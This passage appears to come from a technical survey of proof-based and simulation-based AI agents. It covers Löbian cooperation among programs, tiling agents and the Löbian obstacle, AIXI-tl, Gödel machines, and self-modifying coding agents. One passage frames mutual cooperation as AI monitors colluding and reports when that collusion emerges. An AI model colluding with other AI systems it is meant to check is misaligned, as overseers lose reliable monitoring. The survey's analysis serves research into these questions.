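The general argument covers every k at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a specific k adds only the length of k written out, which grows like log k. If E does not grow too fast, the whole argument fits within k characters when k is large enough.

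The result also covers programs that are not copies of each other. Each program only has to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, within a limit that allows for the length of the other's code. The two limits can differ, as long as both are large enough.

FairBot_k is unexploitable for every k, because the soundness of the theory is enough to guarantee it. If k is too small for any proof, FairBot_k always defects and still gets at least 1. Mutual cooperation, however, requires k to be above a threshold that nobody has calculated. Levine lists this as an open problem and asks for an explicit threshold for one standard proof system. As a first step, he suggests running bounded searches in a weak system to find the smallest k at which two given agents cooperate.

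Running time is a separate problem, because searching through all strings of characters takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs check the proof of mutual cooperation first, they cooperate almost immediately. Programs written by different people would need a search that can find a suitable proof for each opponent, and Critch and colleagues leave open whether such a search can run on an ordinary computer.

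### What the formalisation settled

Critch and colleagues also study FairBot_k's mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large, even though CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot_k. A proof that they will defect makes them defect, so bounded Löb applies again. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot_k meets CUPOD.

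Duclaux and colleagues solved this in 2026 by designing a theory in which swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns the statement one program tries to prove into the statement the other tries to prove, so both searches succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because FairBot_k would then cooperate with a program that defects, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail for every k, so FairBot_k defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

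The Lean formalisation has about 159,000 lines, and language models wrote most of them. It also proves bounded Löb from weaker assumptions, since it doesn't need abbreviations and requires only a polynomial bound on E rather than a proportional one.

The work also corrected a mistake that resembles the five-and-ten problem. Critch and colleagues had defined two programs that search for conditionals:

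- CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".
- DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".

CIMCIC is unexploitable because acting on its proof makes the antecedent true, so the opponent must cooperate. When DIMCID acts on its proof, it makes the antecedent false. A proof that DIMCID will defect is therefore enough to prove the conditional, whatever the opponent does, and DIMCID then defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, DIMCID defects against every program when k is large. This contradicts the 2022 paper's statement that DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot.

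PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited proofs. Its second test requires a proof that FairBot_k's search against DefectBot fails, and such a proof may be longer than the search limit. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search must fail, because a successful search would make the proved statement false. So the program defects, but the shortest proof of this is longer than k characters.

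The bounded PrudentBot uses the same limit on proof length for both tests. Whether it cooperates with itself or with FairBot_k depends on whether the theory can prove, in about k symbols, that it contains no contradiction of about that length, which is an open question in logic. If the theory cannot prove this, PrudentBot defects against both and gets 1 instead of 2. It is unexploitable either way.

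Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. They used eight programs and slightly different payoffs. When programs could read each other's code, every population ended in full cooperation if the researchers assumed that the short consistency proofs do not exist, and about 96% did if the researchers assumed that the proofs exist.

Each program then received only a probability distribution over its possible opponents. Cooperation usually disappeared below a certain level of information. The adapted FairBot also lost its guarantee, because it could prove that the likely opponents would cooperate and then face a different one. The motivation for the work was that AI agents meant to check one another might collude, which in this model means mutual cooperation.

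### Running the opponent instead

A program that searches for proofs must be able to reason about its opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, object that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. A program can still run the network and see what it does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submit Python programs that receive the opponent's code as input, and some of these programs parse the code and adapt to it.

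If two programs simulate each other, neither ever finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes the ε-grounded FairBot, which avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies its action. When two copies meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating anything, and every program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain of simulations contains 20 programs on average.

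This program is easy to write and needs no theorem about self-reference, but its guarantee is slightly weaker than FairBot's. It sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, so its average payoff against DefectBot is 1 − ε. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, independently in each run, the average payoff is 1 − ε + q(1 + ε), which is never less than 1 − ε. Against CooperateBot it gets 2, as FairBot does.

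A related program, NicerBot, predicts its opponent instead of running it. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a version whose probability of cooperating is ε higher than the probability it predicts for its opponent. The paper's objection is that this version is not a best response to itself, because an opponent can cooperate with probability 1 − ε and still receive full cooperation.

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average (1.9 when ε = 0.05), so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then sustain any achievable set of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could limit it to.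 They also prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that programs can reach by comparing source code.

Agents built on the two approaches can also cooperate with each other. Suppose FairBot_k meets an ε-grounded FairBot. If FairBot_k cooperates, its opponent does too, either immediately or by copying it. A short proof that FairBot_k cooperates therefore gives a short proof that its opponent does, which makes FairBot_k cooperate. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, both programs cooperate when k is large enough.

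## An agent that must approve its own successor

An agent that builds another agent, or rewrites its own code, has to prove something about every action the new agent might take, whereas FairBot only has to prove that its opponent will cooperate. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft announced in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013). They say an agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In a later research proposal, *seeking collaborators*, a set of properties tiles if an agent and a successor that both have them will never change them by self-modification.

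### A goal and a harmless alternative

Suppose an agent, the parent, is deciding whether to build a successor. The parent has a single goal G, such as getting a parcel delivered, and it doesn't rank the outcomes that satisfy G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also allow a *null outcome*, in which nothing happens and nobody comes to harm. Call an outcome acceptable if it is either G or the null outcome. The parent takes an action only if its theory T proves

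*if I take this action, the outcome is acceptable.*

This is a threshold certificate with only two levels of utility, acceptable and unacceptable.

The guarantee allows the null outcome because the successor might search for a proof, find none and do nothing. If only G were acceptable, the parent would have to prove in advance that the successor's search would succeed. Allowing the null outcome makes the guarantee weaker, since a successor that leaves every parcel in the depot also satisfies it.

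The successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory T. To build it, the parent needs a proof in T that building it leads to an acceptable outcome. The natural argument, carried out inside T, is this:

1. Suppose I build the successor.
2. If the successor does nothing, the outcome is null and therefore acceptable.
3. If the successor takes some action b, then T proves "if the successor takes b, the outcome is acceptable", because its code lets it act only on such a proof.
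4. The conditional that T proves in line 3 is true.
5. The successor takes b, so the outcome is acceptable.
6. So if I build the successor, the outcome is acceptable.

Lines 3 to 5 repeat the basic guarantee for threshold agents. But the parent has to make this argument in T itself, and line 4 does not follow from anything T can prove.

### Where Löb's theorem stops the argument

Let P be the sentence "if the successor takes b, the outcome is acceptable". Line 4 requires T to prove □P → P for every action b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it already proves P. The parent would therefore have to prove P separately for each possible action before building the successor, which is the work the successor was meant to do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

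A parent that could predict exactly which action its successor will take could check that action alone, without relying on a general claim about the successor. This rarely helps when the successor is more capable than the parent, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle in a report whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). The parent therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms, and the obvious general claim is that whatever the successor proves is true.

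The obstacle applies even to a successor that never acts. Weaver describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence A, the machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in that system, but it can conclude only that A is provable, and it can't infer A from that. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

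Setting a lower threshold does not remove the problem, because the gap in line 4 is between "provable" and "true". That gap remains even if the only unacceptable outcome is a catastrophe. The exception is a successor that is harmless whatever it does, because then the parent can prove each P directly.

### A chain of weaker theories

The parent can complete line 4 if the successor uses a weaker theory than its own. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe the simplest version, which comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T₀ be a standard theory such as ZFC. Each later theory contains the one before it, plus axioms stating that whatever the earlier theory proves is true:

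*Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ together with "if Tₙ proves P, then P", for every P.*

A parent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ has the extra axioms that line 4 requires. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, which has no such axioms, so it cannot use this argument to approve another successor.

An agent that starts with a stronger theory can approve more rewrites, but still only finitely many. If its theory contains every Tₙ, it can approve a successor that uses any one of them, but it has to choose a particular n, which leaves only n more rewrites. Logicians can extend the sequence past all the finite numbers by labelling theories with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agent still runs out of rewrites.

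Each step also weakens the agent's reasoning, even though the agent rewrites itself in order to improve. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, which T₆ itself does not prove. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so an agent cannot use this argument even to justify staying as it is.

### Why the agent should not simply trust itself

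The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory with an axiom scheme stating that whatever the theory itself proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an example that doesn't depend on the details of formal proof.

An agent wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can either press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons as follows:

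1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next step, either I press it, or I have found a proof that the button will get pressed even if I wait again.
3. Whatever I prove at the next step is true.
4. So the button will get pressed either way, and I can wait.

The agent waits, and because it is in the same position at every later step, it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

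An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot use line 3, so it cannot justify waiting. If pressing the button is its default action, it therefore presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and that a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Yudkowsky found a form of the paradox in one attempted solution, and Fallenstein found another in a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

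### Theories that descend without end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which agents can keep approving successors forever. Weaver notes that the agents' deductive power never falls below a level fixed at the start, and calls the constructions clever but nonstandard.

One of them is Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, a name borrowed from programming, where it refers to code that works for many types of data. The theory has an extra symbol κ (kappa) for a natural number that no axiom specifies. It also has these axioms, one for each statement φ about κ:

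*If κ is greater than 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.*

The agent can thus trust its own theory, but at the cost of lowering κ by one. The idea is easiest to follow with a goal of staying safe. Suppose an agent acts only if it proves that its action will keep everything safe for the next κ steps. The parent considers a successor with the same theory and the same rule:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
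2. Otherwise, the successor acts only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps.
3. By the axioms, its action is safe for at least κ − 1 steps.
4. The parent checks that building the successor is safe during the current step, which makes κ steps in all.

The parent has now proved what its rule requires, and the successor can use the same argument about its own successor. From outside the theory, we can see that its theorems hold for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so the theorems are true. If κ is 1, the new axioms add only the claim that the theorems hold for 0, which we have just shown. The same reasoning then applies to 2, 3 and every later number.

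The agent cannot draw that conclusion. Every theorem has to hold when κ is 0, so the theory never proves that κ is greater than 0. When it proves safety for κ steps, it therefore cannot rule out that this means no steps at all.

Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can prove that the next is reliable. Fallenstein and Soares explain that this guarantee covers only statements of the form "for every number m, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" has this form if the environment is computable. If such a statement is false, a computer can find a counterexample. A theory that proved the false statement could also prove that the counterexample is one, so the theory would be inconsistent. An agent can therefore trust the next theory about such statements as long as it knows that the theory is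 consistent.

The goal "someone presses the button eventually" does not have this form, because no finite amount of waiting can refute it. The sequence does not cover goals like this one, which are the ones that lead to procrastination.

Discounting future utility can put some other goals into the required form. Suppose the agent wants to show that a plan earns at least as much as its default, using a total in which later steps count for less and the weights have a finite sum. If the plan falls short, at some finite time the shortfall becomes too large to make up, even if the plan earns the maximum from then on. A computer could find that time, so "this plan is at least as good as the default" has the required form.

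*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reaches a similar result without a sequence of theories. An agent X accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. More exactly, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, neither can Y. X accepts a copy of itself at once, because the required statement is then trivial. The proof that X never loses uses the soundness of PA one step at a time:

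1. X cannot lose in one step, because of how its author built it.
2. PA proves that Y does no worse than X, so Y cannot lose in one step.
3. X can therefore not lose in two steps, since it spends the first step handing over to Y.
4. By the same reasoning, Y cannot lose in two steps, X cannot lose in three, and so on.

We assume in this proof that PA is sound, but X never has to prove that it is. The rule protects an agent from disaster but does not ensure that it achieves anything, because the agent that puts off pressing the button forever also never loses within any finite number of steps.

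### Changing the rule for successors

An agent could instead have a separate rule for self-modification, which permits any successor that uses the same theory and acts only on the same kind of proof. The parent would not need to prove that the successor's theorems are true, because the programmer would have already decided to allow such successors.

This rule works only for things that the programmer thought to describe. An agent might build a factory controller that makes some decisions by proof and others by a fixed timetable, and the rule wouldn't determine whether that counts as a successor. Fallenstein and Soares want an agent to weigh a radical change to its own design with the same tools it uses for any other action, and a separate rule prevents this. The agent also has no reason of its own to think the rule is safe, so it cannot judge whether a proposed change to the rule would be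 an improvement.

A broader rule would let the agent treat "A is provable" as permission for anything that A itself would permit. Weaver shows that this solves the problem of the assistant but leaves others:

- The agent may prove "either A is true or A is provable". Both possibilities should permit the action, but the agent has not proved A, and it has not proved that A is provable.
- The agent may prove that each of the statements A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable. It still cannot infer that A(n) holds for every n.

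Ignoring the word "provable" altogether can turn a theorem into a false statement. PA proves that if it can prove its own consistency, then it can prove 0 = 1. Deleting "can prove" from both places leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver solves this by adding a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence when there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The agent may infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible". The system proves that all its theorems are assertible, so it proves its own soundness in this weaker sense. Weaver then adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This handles the assistant and both of the cases above.

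The system does not allow the step from "assertible" to "true". It also drops the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, for statements about what is assertible. Keeping either one would cause trouble with a sentence that denies its own assertibility. Weaver proves from outside the system that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or that such a sentence is assertible.

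Successors that act on their own are harder, because the parent has to approve all their future decisions at once. Weaver uses repeated assertibility, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that G". The parent may act if it proves that its action makes G assertible κ₁ times over. The successor may act if it proves the same with κ₂ in place of κ₁, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. When the parent reasons about the successor's proof, it has to add one more "assertible", which gives it the κ₁ it needs. The next successor needs one fewer than κ₂. If κ₁ were a definite number such as 7, the chain would end as before, so Weaver leaves the numbers unspecified. He admits that this is nonstandard too and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

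Weaver also mentions a more cautious option, in which the successor may only think and not act, or the machine may rewrite only certain parts of its code. A commenter on *seeking collaborators* prefers research of this sort, which assumes a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm, because the Löbian obstacle makes everything else harder. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system along similar lines, a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level determines how the level below it runs. Anyone, including a language model, can propose a change to an interpreter, but the proposal must include a Lean proof that existing programs will still give the same results. One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplication, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24 while "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would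 double every numerical result.

The test for accepting changes can itself be changed, but only if the change passes the test one level up. The system avoids the Löbian obstacle because no level certifies itself. Everyone involved still has to trust Lean's proof checker.

### Logics without Löb's theorem

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) changes the logic that describes what an agent knows. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and many add *positive introspection*, the principle that an agent who knows something also knows that they know it. Positive introspection is the counterpart of D3 in the proof of Löb's theorem. If the agent can also understand self-referential sentences, Löb's derivation works with "knows" in place of "can prove". Since the logic assumes that everything known is true, Löb's theorem implies that the agent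 knows every sentence, including the false ones.

Ahrenbach keeps the assumption that whatever an agent knows is true but gives up positive introspection, so agents in his logics do not always know whether they know something. They believe a claim only if it seems possible to them that they know it, and they never believe contradictions.

These logics would suit an agent whose knowledge is something other than provability in a theory like PA. A proof-based agent can't give up D3 so easily, because D3 reflects PA's ability to check proofs. Ahrenbach also leaves open how agents with these logics would play the Prisoner's Dilemma and gives no proof that they could approve a successor.

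Other researchers do not require certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system for making heuristic estimates could plausibly trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it. Nobody yet has a clear picture of how such a system would work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

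### A proved $25 that turns into $10

So far, each proof has covered every possible case. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider agents that act on expected utility, the average weighted by probability. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it proves that the action's expected utility is at least $20, and its successor uses a weaker theory, so the parent can trust the successor's proofs. It might seem that the parent can now argue as before that, because the successor acts only on proofs of at least $20 and those proofs are correct, building the successor is worth at least $20 whenever it acts.

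A bet on a coin shows the mistake. The bet pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, and the successor's theory gives heads a probability of 3/8. The expected payoff is

*3/8 × $50 + 5/8 × $10 = $25,*

which is above the threshold. But searching through all possible proofs is slow, so the successor relies on a component that suggests an action together with a proof. This component has already seen the coin, and it suggests the bet only when the coin has landed on tails. The successor checks the proof, finds it correct and accepts the bet. It receives $10 every time.

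The $25 was an average over heads and tails, but the component made sure that the successor would bet only on tails. The agent with the goal G was safe from this because a proof that an action leads to an acceptable outcome covers every way the coin might land, whatever information the component has and whenever it makes its suggestion.

Fallenstein and Soares's model excludes the problem by giving the component only the same observation as the rest of the agent and requiring a proof about the expected utility given that observation. If the observation includes the coin, then on tails the component has to prove that the bet is worth at least $20, which is impossible. If it does not include the coin, the component cannot base its choice on how the coin landed. The parent can then safely combine the cases, because a successor that does well enough after every possible observation also does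 well enough on average.

In place of a fixed sum such as $20, their agent requires a proof that an action is at least as good as a default. The parent's argument for building a similar successor has four steps:

1. After each observation, the successor either takes its own default action or has a proof that its chosen action is at least as good.
2. Those proofs are correct, so the successor does at least as well as its default.
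3. The successor's default is at least as good as the parent's default.
4. So building the successor is at least as good as the parent's default.

Step 2 runs into the Löbian obstacle in the same place as before. If both agents used the same theory, then by Löb's theorem the parent would have to prove that every action the successor could take is at least as good as the successor's default, which means proving that the default is the worst possible policy.

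*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extends the argument to a world described by a graph of causes and effects. The parent can try to program a successor if the attempt is at least as good on average as the parent's default, including the chance that it fails because cosmic rays or rival agents might interfere. One example is Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots can build and program other robots. Soares still has to assume that the parent can prove the successor's theory sound.

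### Why the proof does not extend to a maximising successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not extend their argument to a successor that maximises expected utility. If a threshold successor acts, the parent can infer that there is a proof of getting at least $20, which is the same amount the parent needs. The parent does not have to know which action the successor will take.

A maximising successor chooses the action it ranks highest, but the ranking alone does not show how good any of the actions is. A parent that also maximises has to compare building the successor with its other options, so it needs an estimate of what the successor will achieve. It would usually get this by working out what the successor will do in each situation and what will result. The parent cannot do this for a successor smarter than itself, according to the Vingean principle. MIRI gives this as a reason why expected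 utility maximisation is a poor model of an agent that reasons about improved versions of itself.

If the parent can trust every theorem the successor proves, it can rely on a threshold certificate for the action the successor takes, but it may still not know from a ranking that the successor chose well. A ranking also relies on conditionals about the actions the successor rejects, and as the five-and-ten problem showed, those conditionals can be true merely because the successor rejects those actions.

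Fallenstein and Soares avoid this by assuming a function that gives the expected utility of every action after every observation, whether or not the agent takes it. This function supplies the values that a proof-based agent would have to find by reasoning about itself. Yudkowsky's later MIRI report, *Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers*, discusses expected-utility maximisers that make decisions in stages.

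### Successors with goals of their own

The parent's argument for building a successor requires only that the successor never act without a proof that the outcome will be acceptable. The successor's rule can be stricter. Suppose it acts only if it proves that the parcel will arrive and that the delivery van will return before dark. Any proof of both claims also proves the first, so line 3 of the parent's argument and the guarantee on G still hold. Similarly, a parent with a threshold of $20 can approve a successor with a threshold of $30. It can also approve one that picks its favourite certified action, because the certificates do not depend on how the successor chooses among the actions.

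When this successor builds its own successor, it will require a proof that the new agent's actions satisfy both G and the extra goal. Goals can therefore accumulate along the chain while G remains, but only as long as each agent keeps the rule about proofs as well as the goal. Demski and colleagues argue more generally that a desirable property rarely tiles on its own, because every other property the argument relies on must also carry over to the successor.

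The parent doesn't need to check whether a successor's extra goals are useful, or even possible. A successor that requires the van to return before it has left the depot will never find a proof, so it will never act. The parent can approve that successor too, because the null outcome is acceptable.

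## Programs that rank themselves by proved value

A parent that approves a successor which never acts is safe, but it may achieve nothing. An agent designed to get the best result must rank its options, and two designs from the early 2000s use proofs to do this. AIXI-tl runs many programs and follows the one with the highest proved lower bound on its own expected reward. The Gödel machine rewrites its code when it proves that the rewrite is worth more than continuing without it. Each design has an optimality theorem, but neither theorem shows that the chosen action gives the most utility possible.

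### AIXI-tl follows the highest claim

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent for an unknown environment. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be producing these inputs, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. No algorithm can compute this action exactly. An algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on it, but we can never be sure that the guesses have settled.

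Hutter described a computable version in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Hutter finds that one natural approach, considering only environments that a short, fast program can compute, gives too weak a guarantee, because it covers only rivals that plan by brute force. In chess, the agent would be at least as good as any player that searches every line of play within the time limit, but such players play very poorly.

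AIXI-tl therefore compares whole agents. It runs many candidate programs side by side, and in each cycle every candidate returns an action and a number. The number is a claim about how much reward the candidate would earn, on average, if it stayed in charge from then on. A bad program could win by claiming a billion, so AIXI-tl admits a program p only with a proof of this statement:

*VA(p): in every cycle and after every history, p claims no more than the expected reward of following p from then on.*

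VA stands for "valid approximation", and the expectation uses AIXI's weights. A proof of VA(p) works like a family of threshold certificates, one for each situation, with thresholds that the program sets itself.

The t and l in the agent's name are limits on each program's computing time per cycle and on its length (this t is not a threshold). Let n be the limit on the length of proofs. The algorithm is then:

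```
Setup:
    for each string of n bits:
        if it encodes a proof of VA(p) for some program p, keep p
    discard every program longer than l bits

Each cycle:
    run every remaining program on the history, for at most t steps
        (a program that runs out of time claims 0)
    take the action of the program with the highest claim
    read the next observation and reward
```

A program can qualify without a difficult proof if it checks its own claim in every cycle and claims 0 whenever it cannot justify more, because VA(p) then follows from a simple inspection of its code. But a program that plays superb chess and can prove nothing about its play will also claim 0, and AIXI-tl will not use it as long as another program claims more.

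### What the theorem compares

Hutter proves the following:

*Let p be any program of at most l bits that uses at most t steps per cycle and for which VA(p) has a proof of at most n bits. In every cycle and after every history, the program that AIXI-tl follows claims at least as much as p.*

The proof is immediate, since p is one of the candidates and AIXI-tl picks the one with the highest claimed value. But each cycle takes time proportional to 2ˡ × t, so with l = 100 the agent may have to run about 10³⁰ programs before every action. The setup takes time proportional to n² × 2ⁿ, which is usually far longer, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

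The theorem orders programs by the rewards they claim rather than the rewards they would earn. Suppose only two programs qualify. One would earn 90 but can prove only that it would earn at least 30, while the other would earn 50 and can prove at least 45. AIXI-tl follows the second program and earns 40 less than it would have with the first, which the theorem allows.

Hutter acknowledges that some programs may produce good actions quickly but need far too long to justify them, and that others may never overrate themselves even though no short proof of this exists. He doubts that a sophisticated program could find good actions without any justification, but accepts that the justification might not translate into an estimate of expected reward.

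The highest claim is not even a guarantee for AIXI-tl itself, because each claim assumes that the same program stays in charge. Suppose a program claims 45 and would earn 45 if it stayed in charge, all of it in later cycles. In the next cycle it can prove only 10, so another program with a claim of 20 takes over and earns 20. Neither claim was too high, yet the agent has received less than half of 45. Hutter raises a related worry, that one program may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle. He compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, and expects less trouble when one program replaces another between games.

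Raising AIXI-tl's limits allows programs to claim values closer to the best achievable expected reward. A program can approximate this optimum from below for a fixed number of steps and then claim the value it has reached. With enough steps, its claim comes as close to the optimum as we like. No algorithm approximates the optimum from above in the same way, so AIXI-tl cannot in general compute how much more reward it could expect by acting optimally.

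AIXI-tl avoids the spurious counterfactuals of the five-and-ten problem by keeping the agent separate from its environment. A candidate's claim describes what it would earn by exchanging inputs and outputs with separate environment programs, so the claim makes sense whether or not AIXI-tl follows that candidate. The Löbian obstacle does not arise either, because the designer built in the rule that the agent accepts proved claims, but this means the agent can never change its proof search.

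### The Gödel machine's target theorem

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, objects to this fixed proof search, which can slow an agent down by far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary policy for acting in the world and runs a proof searcher alongside it. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function u. Utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, so time spent searching leaves less time to earn reward.

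The searcher looks for a program called *switchprog*, which would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. One bit of memory, the *switchbit*, controls the decision. If the bit is 1, the machine runs switchprog. If it is 0, the machine continues with its current code and keeps searching. The machine sets the bit to 1 only after proving the *target theorem*:

*u(state with switchbit = 1, environment) > u(state with switchbit = 0, environment).*

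Both sides refer to a moment slightly in the future, because checking the proof and making the switch take time.

This inequality compares something the machine will do with something it will not do, without using a material conditional. The right-hand side takes a description of the machine's state, replaces one bit and evaluates the result, so it keeps its meaning even when the machine switches. The method resembles cutting the arrows into an action in a causal graph, and shares the weakness of ignoring any copy or predictor of the machine whose behaviour is logically tied to the bit, because the environment is identical on both sides.

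Schmidhuber argues that a switch made in this way is globally optimal and not just a greedy step:

1. The machine has proved that switching now is worth more than leaving the bit at 0.
2. Leaving the bit at 0 means continuing to search, and running any better switchprog that the search finds later.
3. The value of leaving the bit at 0 therefore already includes every alternative that the search would go on to adopt.
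4. So running the present switchprog is worth more than waiting for another one.

He assumes only that the axioms are consistent. As with the basic guarantee for threshold agents, however, the argument needs them to be sound unless a finite computation could settle the comparison.

He also uses step 3 to explain what stops a later rewrite from being destructive. The utility of the first rewrite includes the effects of all the rewrites it leads to, so a proof that the first is useful takes the later ones into account. The machine may even change its utility function if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. A relaxed version of the target theorem replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so will not make things worse.

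### An improvement on what?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reply that an improvement can fall far short of the best option. In their asteroid example, saving 1,000 people counts as an improvement.

Suppose that everyone will die under the machine's current policy, and that its search would find a plan for saving everyone only after the impact. The machine can then correctly prove that saving 1,000 people now is worth more than searching further. Switching to the plan that saves 1,000 is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, even though a machine that tried its proofs in a different order might have saved everyone. Schmidhuber acknowledges this when he describes the result as relative to the available resources and the initial search strategy.

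If the search would find the better plan in time, continuing is worth more than saving 1,000, so a sound machine cannot prove the target theorem for the smaller rescue. This makes the Gödel machine more demanding than a meliorizer, which compares each option with a fixed fallback and would accept the smaller rescue in both cases. But before accepting the smaller rescue, the Gödel machine has to prove that further searching is worth less. If it cannot, it keeps searching, even when no better plan exists and the asteroid is getting closer.

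Sometimes the proof is easy because time is short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8.00 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent cannot work out the best route to the supermarket in every detail, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry. In another, the machine starts with AIXI-tl as its policy in an environment where pressing a lever brings reward. A short proof shows that the machine should interrupt AIXI-tl's long setup phase and start pressing.

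A rewrite of the proof searcher is harder to justify. A faster searcher is useful to the extent that it finds good rewrites, which depends on its proofs being correct. The Löbian obstacle prevents the machine from proving in general that they are correct. In his answer about destructive rewrites, Schmidhuber describes what a proof of the target theorem must establish, but he doesn't explain how the machine could establish it for a successor that relies on the same axioms. He grants that some environments and utility functions make every target theorem unprovable.

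Comparing two options is a different task from meeting a threshold or finding a maximum. The following table shows how the three criteria treat a new plan when a third plan, worth 60, is also available:

| | Current plan worth 3, new plan worth 4 | Current plan worth 50, new plan worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new plan worth at least 10? | no | yes |
| Is it better than the current plan? | yes | no |
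| Is it the best plan? | no | no |

A proof of improvement must establish something about one option the agent will give up. A threshold certificate doesn't require this, while a proof that an action is best must cover every option given up.

A comparison can be easier to prove than a threshold because, as Schmidhuber points out, the machine only has to determine which utility is higher, without calculating either. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine may clearly save more time than the change takes, even if nobody can say how much reward the machine will earn in its lifetime. A threshold agent could not use that argument, because it needs a number. But proving that a change improves a terrible plan guarantees very little utility.

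### Replacing the proof with a benchmark

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible Gödel machine as elusive until the arrival of agents built on large language models. These agents mostly drop the proof requirement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present a system that tests each change instead. They argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool meant to help a coding agent may confuse the model that has to use it.

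It begins with one coding agent, made of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model stays fixed while the code around it changes. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
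3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full system beat both a version in which the original agent made all the changes and a version that always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive.

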